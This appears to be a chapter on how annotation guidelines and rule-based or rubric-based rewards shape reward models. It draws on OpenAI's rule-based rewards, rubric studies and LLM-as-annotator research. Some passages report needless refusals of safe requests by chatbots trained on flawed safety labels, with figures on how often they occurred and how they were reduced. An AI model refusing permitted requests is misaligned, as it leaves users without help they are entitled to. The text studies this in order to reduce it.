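The developer can also keep the labels and control for the unwanted feature while training the reward model. Under the project's original guidelines, annotators chose the answer with "consult an adviser" in 60% of otherwise equal pairs. The developer adds a term for the phrase to the formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + b(x_A − x_B))))

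Here x is 1 for an answer with the phrase and 0 for an answer without it. On the otherwise equal pairs, b is about 0.405, which is the bonus the phrase gets without the correction. The developer fixes b at that value, trains the reward model, and leaves b out when scoring new answers. Training then doesn't push the reward model to give the phrase a bonus. If the developer estimated b and the scores at the same time, the preference for the phrase could end up in either.

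This needs no new labels, but it only works for features that software can detect. A phrase is easy to find, but a missing interest calculation is much harder. The correction would also erase the preference for a referral in tax disputes, where the lead wants one, unless x counts the phrase only in questions that aren't about tax disputes. Annotators who read "responsible" as "cautious" probably also rewarded warnings, and the correction would not remove that bonus.

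### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Some of Mu and colleagues' annotators had favoured an American hotline number. The researchers wanted to be able to change a safety policy without collecting new labels, so they had a language model apply the rules during training.

They first split the policy into short statements that are true or false of a reply, such as that it contains a brief apology or that it judges the user. Rules then rank combinations of these statements, much as the annotators' guidelines ranked replies. In the ideal refusal, the chatbot apologises briefly and says it can't help, while a refusal that lectures the user ranks lower.

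A language model reads each reply and answers yes or no to each statement. The researchers use its probability of answering yes, a number between 0 and 1, and add a weighted sum of these numbers to the usual reward:

total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R is the score from a reward model trained only on how helpful annotators found replies. Each φ is the probability that a statement is true, or that the reply belongs to one of five overall classes, such as "ideal". Each w is a weight. There are 18 to 23 of these terms, depending on whether the chatbot should refuse, decline gently or help.

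To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that should be refused, the four were one ideal reply, two flawed refusals and one reply with forbidden content. A program then searched for weights under which a better reply scored at least one point higher than a worse one. The search takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

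The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand, marking which statements were true of each, and compared the model's answers with their own. When the model made mistakes, they reworded the instructions and tried again. This is similar to a pilot round with annotators, except that new wording immediately applies to all the data.

Researchers on the team then judged replies from three finished models without knowing which model had written them.

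| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With annotators' safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it gives needless refusals and dangerous answers equal weight. A developer who worries much more about dangerous answers might prefer the model trained on annotators' safety labels. On unsafe prompts from public conversations, a separate safety checker passed 98.8% of that model's replies, compared with 95.2% for the model with rule-based rewards.

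The method also depends heavily on the model that judges the statements. For four models, from smallest to largest, average accuracy on the researchers' labels was 44% (worse than chance), 68%, 75% and 94%. Even the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4, ranged from 99.6% on threatening language to 82.9% on whether a reply was complete and accurate. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers had tuned the instructions on the same set of replies. Models newer than these, which date from 2024, would presumably do better, but a statement that calls for expert knowledge will probably remain harder to judge than one about an apology.

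### What the weak baseline shows

The gap between 97.1 and 91.7 doesn't show that a model judges safety better than people do, because the experiment didn't compare them on the same data. The annotators' data originally had too few refusals ranked as bad, and the researchers patched it before getting the 91.7 result. For the rule-based rewards, the researchers chose the mix of good and bad replies themselves. A fair comparison would give annotators and the model the same replies and the same yes-or-no statements.

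The baseline does show how an instruction in the guidelines can fail to reach the reward. Annotators knew that a needless refusal was bad, but the reward model was trained on too few examples to learn this. A rule-based reward skips this learning step and penalises a needless refusal whenever the language model produces one in training.

The same property makes it useful for correcting the effects of flawed labels. When the researchers added the rules to the reward model trained on the patched data, needless refusals by a smaller chatbot fell from about 25% to 8%. When they added the rules to a reward model trained on labels from an outdated policy, one measure improved by about 10 points, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that measure was safety or needless refusals.

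Mu and colleagues acknowledge that essays and other subjective work are harder to reduce to such statements. They suggest using rules for requirements that are easy to specify, such as a ban on slang, and human comparisons for the rest.

### Criteria that experts write and models apply

Later projects have extended this approach to criteria written for individual prompts. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment with 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria. One of Google's Gemini models checked responses against the criteria, and its scores were the reward for training a small Qwen model. The checking cost about $12. On 81 prompts kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers used those same 81 prompts to pick the best of ten versions of the model.

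Generic criteria take less work to write but are less useful. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which covers medicine and science, using the same list for every prompt did worse than writing criteria for each prompt, because the shared list missed what each question required. Models wrote the specific criteria, using reference answers in place of an expert's supervision. Criteria written with a reference answer were also better than those written without one at identifying the replies people preferred.

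So experts can contribute without writing every criterion, but their corrections still matter. *RUBAS* (2026), a project on the safety of AI agents, used 200 training examples to compare a set of criteria that people had revised with sets from three models. The revised set was generally stricter, which suggests that people had mainly tightened criteria that were too permissive or too vague. The set from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was closest to the revised one, with an average difference of 0.115. When GPT-5.1 wrote its set five times, the versions differed from each other by about as much (0.120).

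Human-curated criteria don't always work better than model-generated ones. In *Writer-R1* (2026), several models revised their writing using different criteria. The human-curated criteria worked best for LongCat-Flash-Chat, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.838 with them, compared with 0.849 and 0.864 with two model-generated sets. An automatic critic gave these scores, so they don't show which texts readers would prefer.

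A long list of rules also has to be narrowed down for each item. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, started with 100 safety rules written by GPT-4 and trained a model to pick five for each pair of answers. The model favours rules that fit the prompt and on which the two answers differ most. A mistake in the selection could leave out the rule that matters, as it could when annotators are shown only the rules they need.

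### The same guidelines for people and models

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, gave freelancers and models the same guidelines for marking errors in short texts such as weather forecasts and football reports. The freelancers had passed a qualification test. When the researchers checked samples, 45% of the freelancers' marks and 49.5% of the models' were fully correct. The comparison is loose because the models' figure also includes a harder task about propaganda. The freelancers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, and OpenAI's o3-mini cost $3.60.

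The models often flagged a real problem but put it in the wrong category, or flagged harmless details such as a rounded number. The researchers think more descriptive guidelines or extra examples could fix both faults. Some mistakes had nothing to do with the guidelines, as when a model marked wind speeds as missing from data that contained them. People and models also found different errors. Even the models' correct marks overlapped only 24% with the freelancers' marks in location and category. These models are already obsolete, but the freelancers' results still show that human labels aren't a perfect standard.

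A model can help expose a bad guideline. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) examined cases where a model's label differed from the published one. They asked whether the model had misapplied a clear rule, the published label was wrong, or the codebook, as social scientists call their guidelines, was at fault. They kept a separate category for cases that would need a new decision about what the concept means.

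One of their codebooks classifies politicians' statements about European summits. One passage treated statements about what Europe "must" do as purely descriptive, while another allowed statements about the future to claim credit. Clarifying this raised the model's average F1 on new texts from 0.651 to 0.679. Human coders trained by the codebook's author had reached an alpha of 0.78, but independent coders with only the written version reached about 0.43, apparently because some of the rules had existed only in the training sessions.

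A clarification written for one model may not suit another. A change that Tai and Li made for Google's Gemma raised its F1 on one category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. They didn't test whether their revisions helped people, so a developer who rewrites guidelines until a model applies them correctly should still try them on annotators.

### The case for a model, and the case against

A model doesn't get tired, miss a call or work from outdated guidelines. If the finance project used one, the lead could correct a rule in the evening and have new labels for all 72,000 comparisons soon afterwards. At o3-mini's price in the error-marking study, this would cost about $260, though pairs of financial answers may take more work. At that price, the lead would hardly need to consider dropping or reversing labels.

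Models are less consistent than this suggests. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small open models classify political events in news reports. Detailed definitions, examples and rules for hard cases raised the average F1 from 0.457 to 0.633. But when the researchers reversed the order of the codebook's entries, 21.2% of the labels changed, although accuracy stayed at about 62%. Larger models may be more consistent, and the researchers did not compare the models with people, whose labels also depend on the order of questions. A developer can check whether order affects a model's labels by running it twice, with the rules in a different order each time.

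Consistency is also a drawback when the rule is wrong. Suppose a model had received the line "Prefer the more responsible answer" and interpreted "responsible" as "cautious". It might have chosen the answer with the referral in 95% of otherwise equal pairs, compared with 60% for the annotators. The phrase's bonus would then have been 2.94 instead of 0.405. Repeated runs would have agreed almost perfectly, leaving the lead little disagreement to investigate. The 40 annotators produced some disagreement because half of them were indifferent to the phrase.

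Human annotators can also ask what a rule means. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four established codebooks whose definitions of "protest" differ on violence, online protests and strikes, among other things. An annotator who comes across a strike may ask whether it counts, and the researcher then has to decide. A model can produce a plausible label without raising the question, which Halterman and Keith call failing silently.

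They simulated a study of how peaceful protests affect an outcome, using a codebook that didn't specify whether violent events counted. Both the experts' labels and the model's led to a biased estimate, and making the model more accurate only made the biased estimate more precise. The simulation assumes that experts follow the incomplete codebook without asking, so it shows the effect of a gap in the codebook but not how often people would notice one.

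People's advantage over a model here depends on how a project treats them. Annotators who lose pay when they ask questions will also mislabel items without reporting a problem. A developer could tell a model to mark unclear items instead of forcing a label, but a model that confidently misreads a rule won't mark the items it gets wrong.

### What people still have to explain

With a model as the annotator, the finance lead would still have to turn an intention into statements for the model to judge. "The answer contains a needless referral" is a poor statement because the model would have to guess what "needless" means. It would be better to use two statements, "The answer recommends a professional" and "The user faces a tax dispute, a lawsuit or bankruptcy". If the model gives the first a probability of 0.98 and the second 0.05, and the two judgements are independent, the probability of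 a needless referral is 0.98 × (1 − 0.05), or about 0.93. The lead then has to decide how heavy the penalty should be.

The lead also has to label a few hundred answers, preferably with a financial adviser who didn't write the statements. When the model's label differs from the human one, someone has to read the case and work out whether the model's label, the human label or the statement is wrong.

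New kinds of cases are harder to catch. In the project's trial, annotators pointed out that a debt collector's threat to sue isn't a lawsuit. A model might only return a probability of 0.4 for the second statement. The lead would find the case by reviewing everything between 0.2 and 0.8, but would miss it if the model returned 0.02. To catch cases like that, the lead would also have to read a random sample of the confident answers, and then decide whether a written threat should count.
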